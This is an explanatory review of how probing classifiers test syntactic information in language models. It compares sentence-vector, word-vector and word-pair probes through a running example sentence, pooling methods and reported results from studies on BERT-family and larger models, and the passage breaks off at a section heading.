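# Sentence vectors, word vectors and word pairs as units for probing syntax in language models

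## Probes, parse trees and the three units

Syntactic probing tests how much grammatical information a language model's internal states carry. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words in text without being given a grammar. As it processes a sentence, it computes vectors, which are long lists of numbers. A researcher can save these vectors and, without changing the network, train a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict a grammatical fact from them, such as whether a word is a noun or which word is the subject of a verb. If the probe predicts well on sentences it was not trained on, the vectors contain information about that fact.

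The first probing studies probably date from 2015, according to Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), and they tested vectors for single words. Within three years, several groups were also probing vectors for whole sentences. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on the syntactic knowledge of Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Of the 147 probing studies whose outcomes it coded, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, though publication bias may inflate that share.

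That figure lumps together probes that take as input one vector for a whole sentence, the vector of one word, or the vectors of two words.

### The vectors

The simplest word vectors are static. Word2vec and GloVe, two methods from the 2010s, learn one vector for each word in the vocabulary from the words that tend to occur around it. The word has that vector wherever it appears, so "barks" gets the same vector in "the dog barks" as in "the barks of old trees". A contextual vector depends on the surrounding words, so the two uses of "barks" get different vectors. In a 2019 blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, John Hewitt writes both kinds of method as functions. A static method maps one vocabulary item v to one vector h, while a contextual method maps the whole text (w_1, …, w_N) to one vector for each word, (h_1, …, h_N).

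Transformers build their contextual vectors in layers. The input vector at each position encodes the word and its place in the sentence, and each layer then recomputes the vector at every position using vectors from the layer below (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020, *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*). The models they surveyed had between 6 and 24 layers. A researcher therefore has as many vectors for "barks" as the model has layers, and has to pick one or try them all. Graichen and colleagues found 56 studies that reported where in the model probing worked best, and the middle layers were reported most often.

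Models cut text into tokens, which are often only pieces of words, so one word can have several vectors at each layer. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) averages these to get a single vector per word at each layer. BERT, a Google model from 2018, and its variants supply 58% of the results in the review by Graichen and colleagues. BERT computes each vector from the words on both sides, while GPT-style models read from left to right, so their vector at a given word can reflect only that word and what came before it.

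### What an accuracy is worth

In Belinkov's notation, f is the original model, f_l(x) is its representation of the input x at layer l, and the probe g maps f_l(x) to a predicted property z. The probe's accuracy depends on all of these and on the labelled sentences used to train and test g. Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical accuracy of 87.8% would be high or low. To judge that, we need to know how the probe would score on less informative representations than the model's own vectors.

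Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, trained a probe to tell from one sentence vector whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural. Always giving the same answer scores 50.0%. The probe reached 90.3% with vectors from a recurrent network (a pre-Transformer design that processes words in sequence) that had learned to translate English into French. It reached 82.1% with a plain average of the static vectors of the words in the sentence, and 85.8% with vectors from an untrained version of the same network, which had random weights and took those static vectors as input. Learning to translate therefore accounts for 4.5 of the 40.3 points above chance.

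The averaged vectors do so well because sentences contain redundant information. In 75.9% of the test sentences, the subject's grammatical number was also the most common number in the sentence, so a probe could usually be right by choosing the majority number.

Each of these comparisons helps rule out a different alternative explanation for a probe's score. The constant answer shows what score the balance of the labels alone can produce. The lexical baseline, a probe trained on static vectors, shows how much can be predicted from the identity of the words, and the random network shows how much is due to the architecture. A further check, the control task, trains the probe on random labels to measure how much it can memorise. A score that passes all these checks shows only that the information can be read from the model's vectors. As Belinkov stresses, it does not show whether the model uses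 that information to predict words, because the probe is trained afterwards and plays no part in the model's predictions.

### Two kinds of tree

Much of what probes look for is tree-shaped. Words combine into groups, and the groups into larger groups, in a way that word order alone does not settle: "she saw the man with the telescope" has two readings and one order. Linguists have two main ways of drawing this structure, and a single sentence will do to show both:

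> The dog near the cats barks.

A constituency tree groups the words into nested phrases. "The dog" is a noun phrase, and so is "the cats". "Near the cats" is a prepositional phrase, which joins "the dog" to make a larger noun phrase, and that phrase combines with the verb phrase "barks" to make the sentence. In brackets:

`[[[The dog] [near [the cats]]] [barks]]`

A dependency tree has no phrases in it, only words and links between them. One word is the root, and every other word depends on exactly one word, its head. The root of the example is "barks":

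```
barks
└── dog
    ├── The
    └── cats
        ├── near
        └── the
```

The parse tree of "The dog near the cats barks" joins its six words with five links: dog–barks, The–dog, cats–dog, near–cats and the–cats. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Cats" is next to "barks" in the sentence, but the path between them goes through "dog", so their tree distance is two. "Dog" and "barks" have a tree distance of one, although they are four words apart in the sentence.

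This mismatch makes the sentence useful for testing. An English verb agrees with its subject, however many words separate them, and anyone who went by the nearest noun would write "the dog near the cats bark". *Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021) discusses the classic example, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Joining each word of the running example to the next one still recovers two of the five links, The–dog and the–cats, without using any grammar. A probe that finds 40% of the links in such a sentence therefore does no better than this method, so its score is not evidence that it has found syntax.

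As Hewitt points out, anyone who knows the tree distance between every two words can also rebuild the tree's links by picking out the pairs at distance 1. In the example, these are five of the 15 pairs. The distances don't show which word in a linked pair is the head. Finding the head requires each word's depth, the number of links between it and the root: 0 for "barks", 1 for "dog", 2 for "The" and "cats", and 3 for "near" and "the". The deeper word of a linked pair is the dependent. The depth of the whole tree is the depth of its deepest word, here 3.

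All these numbers depend on the annotation scheme. The links above follow Universal Dependencies, a scheme meant to work across languages, whose guidelines (Universal Dependencies' *Syntax*) attach function words such as "near" to content words such as "cats". According to the same guidelines, many versions of dependency grammar do the opposite. Under the opposite rule, "near" would depend on "dog" and "cats" on "near", and "cats" would be three links from "barks". Kulmizev and Nivre report an earlier comparison of Universal Dependencies with a scheme of that sort. A probe recovered both about equally well for some collections of parsed sentences, but did clearly better with one or the other for the rest. A poor score can thus result from the choice of scheme. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) found that accuracy also varies widely from one type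 of dependency to another, which a single figure for "syntax" hides.

### Three units

The probed unit is the probe's input for each prediction. It can be a sentence vector s, the vector h_i of the sentence's i-th word, or a pair of word vectors (h_i, h_j).

A probe on a sentence vector s computes g(s). The vector has the same length whether the sentence has six words or sixty. A common way to get it is to pool the word vectors, for example by averaging them. Such a probe can be used to predict the depth of a sentence's parse tree, which is three links for the example sentence.

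A probe on a word vector computes g(h_i), one word at a time. Given the vector of "barks", it might have to decide whether the word is a noun or a verb. Context helps here because the spelling fits both.

A probe on a word pair computes g(h_i, h_j), where h_i and h_j are the vectors of the two words. For example, it might predict from the vectors of "dog" and "barks" whether the two words are linked. The researcher must first combine the vectors into one input, a word-pair representation, by joining them end to end, multiplying them or subtracting one from the other. Kulmizev and Nivre also distinguish single words from pairs. In their example, a probe can predict the part of speech of "keys" from one vector, but it receives the vectors of both "keys" and "are" to predict the subject link.

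The three units also differ in how many predictions they require. Limisiewicz and Mareček note that recovering a dependency tree is more demanding than tagging words, because the probe must make a prediction for every pair of words. In the running example, the probe makes one prediction for the sentence vector, six for the words and fifteen for the pairs, or thirty if it must also distinguish head from dependent by the order of its inputs.

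### Unit and target

Researchers can choose a probe's target, which is what the probe must predict, independently of its unit. In many experiments, the unit and the target are at different levels, such as sentence and word. In the subject-number experiment of Conneau and colleagues, for example, the unit was a whole sentence and the target was a property of one noun.

In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) distinguish the probed word, whose vector the probe takes as input, from the target word, whose property the probe predicts. For "The lawyer questioned the judge", one of their probes takes the verb's vector as input and predicts whether the subject is animate.

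Miaschi and Dell'Orletta (2020), in *Contextual and Non-Contextual Word Embeddings*, used a single word's vector to predict properties of the whole sentence, including the depth of its parse tree. When they used BERT's vector for the last token, taken from one of the lower layers, their predictions of the syntactic properties had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the true values. The static Word2vec vector of the same token gave 0.12. The difference shows that a contextual vector contains a good deal of information about the rest of its sentence, but it probably overstates how much syntactic information BERT's vector encodes. Sentence length alone correlates with those properties at 0.44, and a contextual vector may well encode length, while the static vector of a final token hardly can.

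Crossing the three units with three sorts of target gives nine kinds of question, all of which the running example can illustrate:

| Probed unit | Target: one word | Target: two words | Target: the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence vector | Is the main subject singular or plural? (singular) | Does the subject come before its verb? (yes) | How deep is the tree? (three links) |
| Word vector | From "barks": noun or verb? (verb) | From "dog": what type of link joins it to its head? (subject) | From "cats": how deep is the tree? (three links) |
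| Word pair | From "dog" and "barks": is the first word singular? (yes) | From "cats" and "barks": how many links apart are they? (two) | From all 15 pairs in turn: which tree fits the distances? (the one drawn above) |

The bottom right cell differs slightly from the others in that the probe still predicts one distance at a time, and a separate procedure assembles the tree from those distances.

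It is hard to know what a researcher can conclude about a model when a probe succeeds or fails at each unit. Suppose a probe correctly predicts from the vector of "barks" that the subject is singular. The verb's ending already marks number, so a static vector would have worked just as well. When Klafka and Ettinger tested for the number of the subject, they avoided this problem by using past-tense verbs, which have the same form for singular and plural subjects. They also checked that static GloVe vectors stayed at chance for every word except the target word, so that success on any other word had to come from context.

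A probe's failure can also be misleading. In the same experiments, probes on the vectors of GPT, an early OpenAI model, performed at chance for every word before the target word, because GPT reads from left to right and had not yet reached the target. Such a model also computes its vector for "dog" before it reaches "barks", so a probe on that vector alone could do no better than guess which verb "dog" belongs to. A probe that reads both vectors might easily find the link.

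## Sentence vectors: properties read from one vector per sentence

A sentence vector draws on every word in the sentence, so a probe that reads it always has input from both the subject and the verb. But a thirty-word sentence has thirty word vectors, and a single vector of the same width holds only a thirtieth as many numbers. Which information is lost depends on how the researcher makes the sentence vector.

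### From many vectors to one

The simplest way is to add up the word vectors and divide by their number: s = (h_1 + … + h_N) / N. If the word vectors are static, the result does not depend on word order at all. These two sentences consist of the same six words:

> The dog near the cats barked.
>
> The cats near the dog barked.

One subject is singular and the other plural, but the two averages are identical, so a probe has to give both sentences the same answer and will be wrong about one of them. Contextual vectors give the two sentences different averages, but only because the model has already adjusted each word's vector to its surroundings.

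Max pooling keeps the largest value in each dimension across the words of a sentence. Suppose one dimension is 1 for plural nouns and 0 for all other words. Its maximum is 1 whether the sentence has one plural noun or five, while its average would be 1/6 in the sentences above and would rise with each additional plural noun. Max pooling therefore loses counts and, like averaging, does not record which word a value came from.

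A recurrent network updates a single vector as it reads, so researchers can take its last state as the sentence vector. Early words affect that state only through all the later updates, so their influence may fade. Conneau and colleagues compared the last state with max pooling in BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read the sentence in both directions and join the two resulting vectors at each word. Max pooling did better on all their tasks except sentence length.

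BERT and its relatives place a special classification token in front of the text. The token stands for no word, and its vector can draw on the whole sentence. How much the vector contains about the sentence depends on training. BERT's training included a sentence-level task, predicting whether one sentence follows another, but its variant RoBERTa was trained without it.

In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token's vector can draw on the whole sentence, so it is the obvious choice for a sentence vector. However, the model computes that vector to predict what comes next, and the last token is often just a full stop. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) informally tried last-token vectors and found the same patterns as with other methods, but weaker.

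Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, measured how much the choice matters. They took four models of the BERT family and represented each sentence in three ways: by the average of its tokens, by the classification token, and by one token picked at random. They then trained linear probes on FlashHolmes, a benchmark of 216 probing tasks. These are the mean scores on the syntactic tasks, where 1 would be perfect:

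| Model | Average of tokens | Classification token | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.752 | 0.705 | 0.577 |
| RoBERTa | 0.723 | 0.435 | 0.547 |
| DeBERTa | 0.795 | 0.622 | 0.596 |
| Electra | 0.819 | 0.774 | 0.615 |

The average of the token vectors does best for every model. RoBERTa's classification token does worse than a random token, perhaps because it had no use in training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Electra's classification token does well even though Electra's training task, detecting words that another model has swapped in, also concerns single tokens.

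Someone who tested only RoBERTa's classification token might have concluded that the model encodes little syntax. Comparing the directions of the vectors would not have revealed the problem. RoBERTa's three vectors for a sentence point in almost the same direction but give very different scores, while Electra's average and classification vectors are nearly at right angles and give similar scores. Nastase and Merlo say the same of DeBERTa, but its scores of 0.795 and 0.622 are not close.

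### Length, words and order

Some of the first probing experiments on sentence vectors appeared in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016). They tested whether a vector preserved a sentence's length, its words and their order, but did not test for grammar. Adi and colleagues trained their probes on examples from 150,000 Wikipedia sentences. They compared averages of static word2vec vectors with the last state of an autoencoder, a recurrent network that learns to compress a sentence into one vector and to reconstruct the sentence from it.

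In the length task, the probe assigned each sentence to one of eight length ranges. Always choosing the most common range gave an accuracy of 20.1%. With enough dimensions, the autoencoder's vectors let the probe reach 82% to 87%. Averaged word vectors gave 45% to 65%, which surprised the researchers because dividing by the number of words should remove information about length.

Their explanation is statistical. If each of the d coordinates of a word vector varies independently around zero with variance σ², the average of N such vectors has variance σ²/N in each coordinate, so its expected squared length is dσ²/N. The average for a 24-word sentence would then be about half as long as the average for a 6-word one. Adi and colleagues found that the averaged vectors did shrink as sentences grew. When they replaced every word with a random one from the dictionary, accuracy fell only slightly,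 so the probe wasn't relying on words typical of long sentences.

Six years later, Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, tested the explanation more directly, with averages of static GloVe vectors. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes on the intact vectors scored 0.948 for sentence length. When they gave every vector a random length but kept its direction, the score fell only to 0.938. When they did the reverse, keeping only the vector's length, it fell to 0.548. So the shrinking does carry some information about sentence length, but the probe does almost as well without it. One possible reason is that real word vectors are not centred on zero. The more words go into an average, the closer its direction comes to that of the mean word vector, and a probe could use this too.

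Averages also scored 70% on word order, against 50% for guessing. An average cannot preserve word order, so the information must have come from the rest of the input. The probe received the sentence vector joined to the static vectors of two words from the sentence, and had to predict which word came first. The two words alone can suggest the answer, because some English words tend to appear in certain positions. "The", for example, seldom ends a sentence. When Adi and colleagues removed the sentence vector and left only the two words, accuracy dropped by about three points. When they shuffled the words of each sentence, which removed these regularities, accuracy dropped to chance.

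The autoencoder's vectors passed both checks. With 1,000-dimensional vectors, the probe reached 91% accuracy on word order, and it did almost as well on shuffled sentences. Its accuracy was much lower without the vectors. These results are good evidence that the vector itself encodes order.

The word-content task also had a mixed input, made up of a sentence vector and the vector of a word that might or might not be in the sentence. Only the length task, then, probed a sentence vector alone. Conneau and colleagues objected to mixed inputs and designed all their tasks so that the probe reads only one sentence vector. In their word-content task, the probe chose which of 1,000 words a sentence contained.

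### Ten tasks for one vector

Conneau and colleagues built ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences from a corpus of books. Two concern surface properties, namely the sentence's length and which words it contains. Three are syntactic: whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, how deep the constituency tree is, and which phrases are at the top of that tree. The other five concern meaning: the tense of the main verb, the number of its subject, the number of its object, whether a noun or verb has been replaced, and whether two joined clauses are in their original order. Conneau and colleagues call these five semantic but admit that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary.

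The tree-depth task uses the constituency tree, so its depths do not match the dependency depths given earlier for the running example. They range from 5 to 12, giving eight classes. The top-constituents task, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2016, has twenty classes. "The dog near the cats barks." belongs to the class "noun phrase, verb phrase, full stop".

Deep trees tend to occur in long sentences, so a probe could do well on the depth task by using only sentence length. Conneau and colleagues therefore sampled sentences so that depth and length were not correlated. A classifier given only the length then scored 18.1%, against 17.9% for always giving the same answer. For the tense and number tasks, they also split the data so that no target word occurred in both the training and test sentences, which meant that memorising "dog" as singular would not help a probe on the test.

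The table gives the results for three of the tasks, in per cent. The trained networks had learned to translate from English into French.

| Input to the probe | Tree depth | Top constituents | Subject number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (constant answer) | 17.9 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| Sentence length only | 18.1 | 9.3 | 50.3 |
| Average of static vectors | 37.1 | 68.1 | 82.1 |
| Untrained BiLSTM, last state | 28.5 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
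| Untrained BiLSTM, max pooling | 46.2 | 71.8 | 85.8 |
| Trained BiLSTM, last state | 42.4 | 81.6 | 89.7 |
| Trained BiLSTM, max pooling | 51.7 | 81.9 | 90.3 |

With max pooling, the untrained network already gets most of the trained network's score on the two syntactic tasks, as it did for subject number. Learning to translate adds 5.5 points on tree depth and 10.1 on top constituents. With the last state, it adds 13.9 points on tree depth and 5.3 on top constituents. Which property gains more from translation training therefore depends on the pooling method, because pooling changes both the untrained baseline and the trained score.

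High scores also need careful interpretation, because the labels come from an automatic parser that makes mistakes. After checking 200 sentences per task by hand, Conneau and colleagues estimated that the parser was right in 84% of cases for tree depth and top constituents, and in 88% for subject number. On subject number, predictions from the trained network with max pooling match the parser's labels more often than those labels match a linguist's judgment. Another network, trained to output the same parser's trees, reached 95.1% on subject number, and the researchers concluded that it had learned the parser's errors.

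Averaged static vectors scored 68.1% on top constituents, which seems odd because they don't encode phrases or word order. (They scored 50.8%, about chance, on the task with swapped neighbours, which depends only on word order.) Conneau and colleagues suspect that the probe uses parts of speech. A question like "How long before you leave us again?" has to contain a question word and will often contain an auxiliary verb. Both affect the average, so the probe can guess the sentence type from the kinds of words in the sentence.

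BERT came out later the same year, and its contextual vectors might have been expected to do far better. Klubička and Kelleher ran the same ten tasks on averages of BERT's final-layer vectors and on averages of GloVe vectors:

| Task | GloVe average | BERT average |
|---|---|---|
| Tree depth | 0.780 | 0.775 |
| Top constituents | 0.951 | 0.956 |
| Subject number | 0.811 | 0.907 |
| Swapped neighbours | 0.502 | 0.938 |

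BERT's vectors are much better than static vectors for detecting swapped words and clearly better for identifying subject number, but barely better on the two tasks about tree shape. BERT's score of 0.956 on top constituents would look strong if reported alone, but static vectors nearly match it. These results don't show that BERT fails to represent tree shape. The vectors came from the last layer, and syntax is usually easiest to read from the middle layers, as Graichen and colleagues found. Averaging may also have destroyed information that the individual vectors contained.

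### When the majority is right

A probe that goes by the majority number, as described earlier, gets subject number right for 75.9% of the test sentences without knowing which noun is the subject. This weakens the task as evidence that a vector encodes sentence structure, although it looks like the best of these tasks for showing that. The problem was worse for tense, where the main verb matched the majority tense in 95.2% of cases.

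Even if a probe is right about every sentence in which the subject goes with the majority, it scores only 75.9%. To reach 90.3%, as the trained BiLSTM did, it must also be right about at least about 60% of the sentences where the majority doesn't help. The same calculation gives at least 41% for the untrained BiLSTM and at least 26% for averaged static vectors. But a probe that followed the majority and guessed at random on the remaining sentences would score about 88%, so even 90.3% is only weak evidence that the vector singles out the subject.

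It is easy to write a sentence in which the majority misleads:

> The dog near the cats and the birds barked.

The subject is singular but the other two nouns are plural, so a probe that has only learned to detect the number of most nouns will predict "plural". The verb needs to be in the past tense because "barks" would show that the subject is singular.

A few such sentences would show up the majority rule, but they would not rule out other shortcuts. In this sentence, for example, the subject is also the first noun. A stricter test uses the same words throughout:

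> The dog near the cats barked. (singular)
>
> The cats near the dog barked. (plural)
>
> Near the cats the dog barked. (singular)
>
> Near the dog the cats barked. (plural)

Each sentence has one singular and one plural noun, so neither number is in the majority. Averages of static vectors are the same for all four sentences, so any probe on them will be right exactly half the time. Going by the first noun or by the noun nearest the verb also gives two right answers out of four. A probe could still learn to ignore whatever noun follows "near", so the test sentences would need prepositions that the training sentences lacked. But if a probe on a sentence vector did well on a large set of this kind, its success would be hard to explain unless the vector contained some information about which noun is the subject.

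Similar ready-made data exist. BLiMP, by far the most used benchmark in the review by Graichen and colleagues, consists of minimal pairs, sentences that differ as little as possible, one grammatical and one not, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". FlashHolmes includes probing tasks made from BLiMP and a similar collection called Zorro, so the results of Nastase and Merlo show what happens to sentence vectors when a second noun interferes.

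Averages of BERT's vectors scored 0.779 and 0.750 on two sets of pairs that test agreement between a verb and a regular plural or singular subject. The scores fell to 0.537 on pairs with a distracting noun and to 0.600 on pairs with a distracting relative clause. Electra's scores also fell, from 0.930 and 0.957 to 0.864 and 0.723. On agreement across a prepositional phrase, the construction in the running example, BERT scored 0.643, RoBERTa 0.757, DeBERTa 0.868 and Electra 0.971.

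A probe can therefore read agreement from some sentence vectors even when a prepositional phrase separates the subject from its verb. The ranking of the models is less informative than it seems, because their training differed. The BERT and RoBERTa models in this study were multilingual and had to share their capacity among many languages, while the test sentences were English. Electra was also trained to detect words that do not belong, which include verbs with the wrong ending.

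### Where the information was

Even a perfect score on balanced sentences doesn't show which word vectors held the information. When a probe reads the subject's number from the average of a model's word vectors, that information may have been in the vector of "dog", because the noun is singular, or in the vector of "barked", because the model had linked the verb to its subject. The model may also have spread it over all six words.

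The average does not distinguish these cases. Adding a vector v to h_2, the vector of "dog", changes the average by v/N, and so does adding v to h_6, the vector of "barked". No probe can recover from the average which word's vector was changed. This is the localisation objection to sentence vectors. It also applies to max pooling, which keeps the largest value but not the position it came from.

Carefully designed data can show what a sentence vector contains, but not where the model stores that information. Balanced sets and minimal pairs exclude many of the shortcuts that would let a probe succeed without any syntactic information. If only the subject's number distinguishes the two answers, a successful probe shows that the vector contains that number. To find out whether the model stores a noun's number at its verb, researchers have to probe the verb's own vector or use a method such as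 edge probing, which reads only the vectors of the words in question.

In contextual models, the information may not be stored in a single place. Nastase and Merlo tested this with 4,004 artificial English sentences, each made of a noun phrase, up to two prepositional phrases and a verb phrase. Every noun could be singular or plural and the verb agreed with the subject, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 patterns. They trained a network to compress each sentence vector into five numbers, then use those numbers to pick out another sentence with the same pattern from a set that also included seven sentences with different patterns.

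With averaged vectors, the system scored 0.999 for BERT and 0.997 for Electra. With the vector of one random token from each sentence, it scored 0.997 for both. A system trained on averages also worked on random tokens without further training, so the two kinds of vector must encode the pattern in similar ways. The vector of any word in these sentences is enough to identify the pattern of the whole sentence. RoBERTa's scores were somewhat lower, and DeBERTa's were poor in all versions (0.327 at best), although its averaged vectors had done well on the syntactic tasks in FlashHolmes.

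Sentence vectors could produce these scores without representing phrases. Each extra prepositional phrase makes a sentence longer, so length alone could separate sentences with zero, one and two such phrases. Nastase and Merlo cite their earlier work, which suggests that sentence vectors contain clues, such as phrase boundaries and number, from which a system can assemble the pattern, rather than the pattern itself. Without a comparison with static vectors, it is also hard to tell how many of the clues come from context.

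### How the probe changes the result

The comparisons so far don't consider how the choice of probe affects the results. Conneau and colleagues used a small neural network trained on 100,000 sentences so that the probe could find information a simpler classifier would miss. But a powerful probe with that much data may learn the task by itself.

Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, tested whether the choice of classifier and training set size affects which encoder (method of making sentence vectors) comes out best. They ran nine probing tasks on seven encoders, including averaged static vectors, untrained recurrent networks and averaged BERT vectors. They used four types of classifier and six training set sizes, from 2,000 to 100,000 sentences, and compared the encoders' scores across the 24 combinations.

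The two kinds of probe researchers use most, logistic regression and small neural networks, agreed fairly well. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.79, though it fell to 0.48 for the worst combination of training set sizes. Logistic regression and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, had an average correlation of only 0.20. Training sets of 2,000 and 100,000 sentences gave the results least like those from other sizes, and 100,000 is the size Conneau and colleagues had made standard. Logistic regression with 10,000 sentences came closest to the ranking with the most support overall.

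Eger and colleagues point out that a probe can agree with other probes and still be wrong. Each correlation also rests on only seven pairs of numbers, one for each encoder. But their results suggest that one encoder's lead of a few points over another may vanish with a different probe or in another language. When they repeated the experiment in Turkish, Russian and Georgian, using the setting that had proved most stable, the encoders' scores mostly had little or no correlation with their scores in English. Scores in the three languages correlated better with one another. All three have richer word endings than English does, so number and agreement may be easier or harder to pool than in English.

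### Sentence vectors in large language models

Most of this evidence comes from recurrent networks and from BERT and its relatives, which are small by today's standards. Acevedo and colleagues studied DeepSeek-V3, a left-to-right model with 671 billion parameters, and confirmed their main results on two smaller models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b. They had chatbots write about 2,000 pairs of short English sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush".

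They made sentence vectors from the last six tokens by either averaging the six vectors or joining them end to end. Joining preserves order but makes the vector six times as long. To measure how much syntax the vectors share, they first found each original sentence's nearest neighbour among the other originals. They then looked up the twins of those two sentences and ranked how close one twin was to the other, compared with all the rest. They did the same in the opposite direction and rescaled the average rank so that 0 means no relation and 1 means that the nearest neighbours always match.

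Joined vectors scored above 0.7 in every layer of DeepSeek-V3. Averaged vectors scored lower in every layer, but always above 0.4. For pairs with the same meaning but different syntax, averaging instead raised the similarity. This makes sense, because a paraphrase expresses the same content in a different order. A pooling method that works well for comparing meanings may therefore be bad for probing syntax.

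Acevedo and colleagues also trained a linear probe to tell from the vector which of 96 part-of-speech sequences a sentence had. It was right for 85% of the sentences. They then computed a syntactic centroid S for each sentence, which is the average vector of other sentences with the same sequence, and removed from the sentence vector X whatever lay in that direction:

`X − (X·S / |S|²) S`

Accuracy fell to 10%. Removing the centroid of a different, randomly chosen sequence left it at 81%, and removing a centroid for the sentence's meaning, computed from translations into six languages, left it at 85%. So the information the probe uses lies largely along one direction for each sequence and is mostly separate from meaning.

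However, the 85% figure comes from the vectors of the last three tokens joined in order, not from pooled vectors. Reaching it doesn't require much context, since most English words indicate their part of speech on their own. The similarity between twins was already high in the first layers, where the model has used little context, which also suggests that it comes from the words themselves. Sentence length may have helped too, because twins always have the same number of words.

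A sequence of parts of speech also doesn't fully determine a sentence's tree. In an example from Acevedo and colleagues, "I ate the mango with a spoon" has the same sequence as "I liked the twist in the plot" but a different tree. The trees differ in a single link: "spoon" depends on the verb "ate", while "plot" depends on the noun "twist". A probe could therefore predict the right sequence for both sentences without distinguishing their trees. Acevedo and colleagues checked samples of their sentences and found that each sequence nearly always went with one structure, so the ambiguity has little effect on their comparison.

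## Word vectors: properties read from one word at a time

A probe that reads one word's vector avoids the localisation problem of sentence vectors, because whatever it finds must be in that vector. The simplest such probe is linear: it multiplies the vector h_i by a matrix A, adds a constant b and turns the resulting scores, one for each possible label, into probabilities:

`g(h_i) = softmax(A·h_i + b)`

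A multilayer probe has one or more hidden layers between the vector and the scores, which let it combine features in ways that a linear probe can't. Both kinds label "barks" without access to the vector of "dog" or the label they gave "dog".

Word vectors are appealing largely because the probe sees only one word's vector at a time. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, reject the usual reasoning behind this restriction because the vector may contain traces of the other words. As they describe it, the reasoning is that a probe with only one vector cannot work out how several words relate, so if it predicts a syntactic label well, the model must already have put the necessary information into the vector.

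### From parts of speech to phrases

Part of speech is the simplest of the usual targets. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, trained linear probes to predict it for words in the Penn Treebank, a collection of newswire sentences with hand-made parse trees. The probes were right for 90.5% of words with static GloVe vectors, 97.3% with the best layer of ELMo (a recurrent language model from 2018) and 96.7% with the larger version of BERT. Context can help only with ambiguous words such as "barks".

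A supertag is a more detailed category that also records what a word combines with. In combinatory categorial grammar, a word tagged `X\Y` combines with a Y on its left to make an X, and a word tagged `X/Y` combines with a Y on its right to make an X. "Barks" in the running example is `S\NP` because it combines with a noun phrase (NP) on its left to make a sentence (S). A transitive verb such as "build" is `(S\NP)/NP` because it also needs an object on its right. *Exploring the Syntactic Abilities of RNNs with Multi-task Learning* (2017) explains that only a few parses remain possible once every word has its supertag. According to *Something Old, Something New* (2021), this is why Bangalore and Joshi called supertagging "almost parsing" in 1999.

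A word's supertag can depend on the shape of the tree. In "she saw the man with the telescope", "with" is `(NP\NP)/NP` if the man has the telescope, because "with the telescope" then modifies a noun phrase. If she is looking through it, the phrase modifies the verb phrase and "with" has a different supertag. A static vector for "with" is the same in both readings, so a probe must predict the same supertag from it. Liu and colleagues found that GloVe vectors scored 71.6% on supertags and BERT's scored 94.3%, close to the 94.7% of the best earlier purpose-built system. Context therefore added 22.7 points on supertags, compared with 6.2 on parts of speech.

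Phrase labels go further up the tree. Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, predicted the labels of the three phrases above each word, which they called its parent, grandparent and great-grandparent. For the two nouns of the running example, these are:

| Word | Parent | Grandparent | Great-grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | noun phrase ("the dog") | noun phrase ("the dog near the cats") | sentence |
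| cats | noun phrase ("the cats") | prepositional phrase ("near the cats") | noun phrase ("the dog near the cats") |

"Dog" and "cats" are both nouns directly inside a noun phrase, and their labels differ only from the grandparent upwards. If the two words swapped places, they would swap these labels too, so word identity is little help in predicting them.

Blevins and colleagues probed four recurrent networks, each trained for a different purpose. These are their results for the language model, in per cent, from a probe with one hidden layer. The baseline, which gives each word its most frequent label in training, beat GloVe vectors on every task.

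| Target | Baseline | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.0 | 86.1 | 90.9 | 93.6 | 93.0 | 91.7 |
| Parent | 81.9 | 81.3 | 87.2 | 92.3 | 91.4 | 90.0 |
| Grandparent | 54.2 | 52.4 | 62.5 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 71.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 45.1 | 42.5 | 47.0 | 64.2 | 63.0 | 59.7 |

Accuracy falls with every step up the tree, but the gain over the baseline is largest for the grandparent (24.4 points) and smallest for the part of speech (5.6). Part-of-speech accuracy is therefore the weakest evidence that the model has used context, even though it is the highest score.

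Blevins and colleagues also concluded that deeper layers capture higher parts of the tree. In a network trained to label who did what to whom, parts of speech were easiest to read from layer 1, parents from layer 2, and grandparents and great-grandparents from layer 3. The language model fits this pattern less well, since layer 2 was best for all four. But moving from layer 1 to layer 2 added 16 points for grandparents and under 3 for parts of speech, so the higher labels depend more on the second layer.

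The choice of probe matters more for labels high in the tree. For great-grandparent labels, Liu and colleagues got 67.5% from ELMo with a linear probe and 78.8% with a multilayer one. A small recurrent network, which also reads the vectors of the preceding words, reached 85.0% despite having slightly fewer parameters than the multilayer probe. Liu and colleagues concluded that ELMo's vectors don't contain the information needed for this task. A safer conclusion is that a word's own vector doesn't make all of that information available, but a trained network can work out more of it from the vectors of several words.

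### Which vector is the word's vector?

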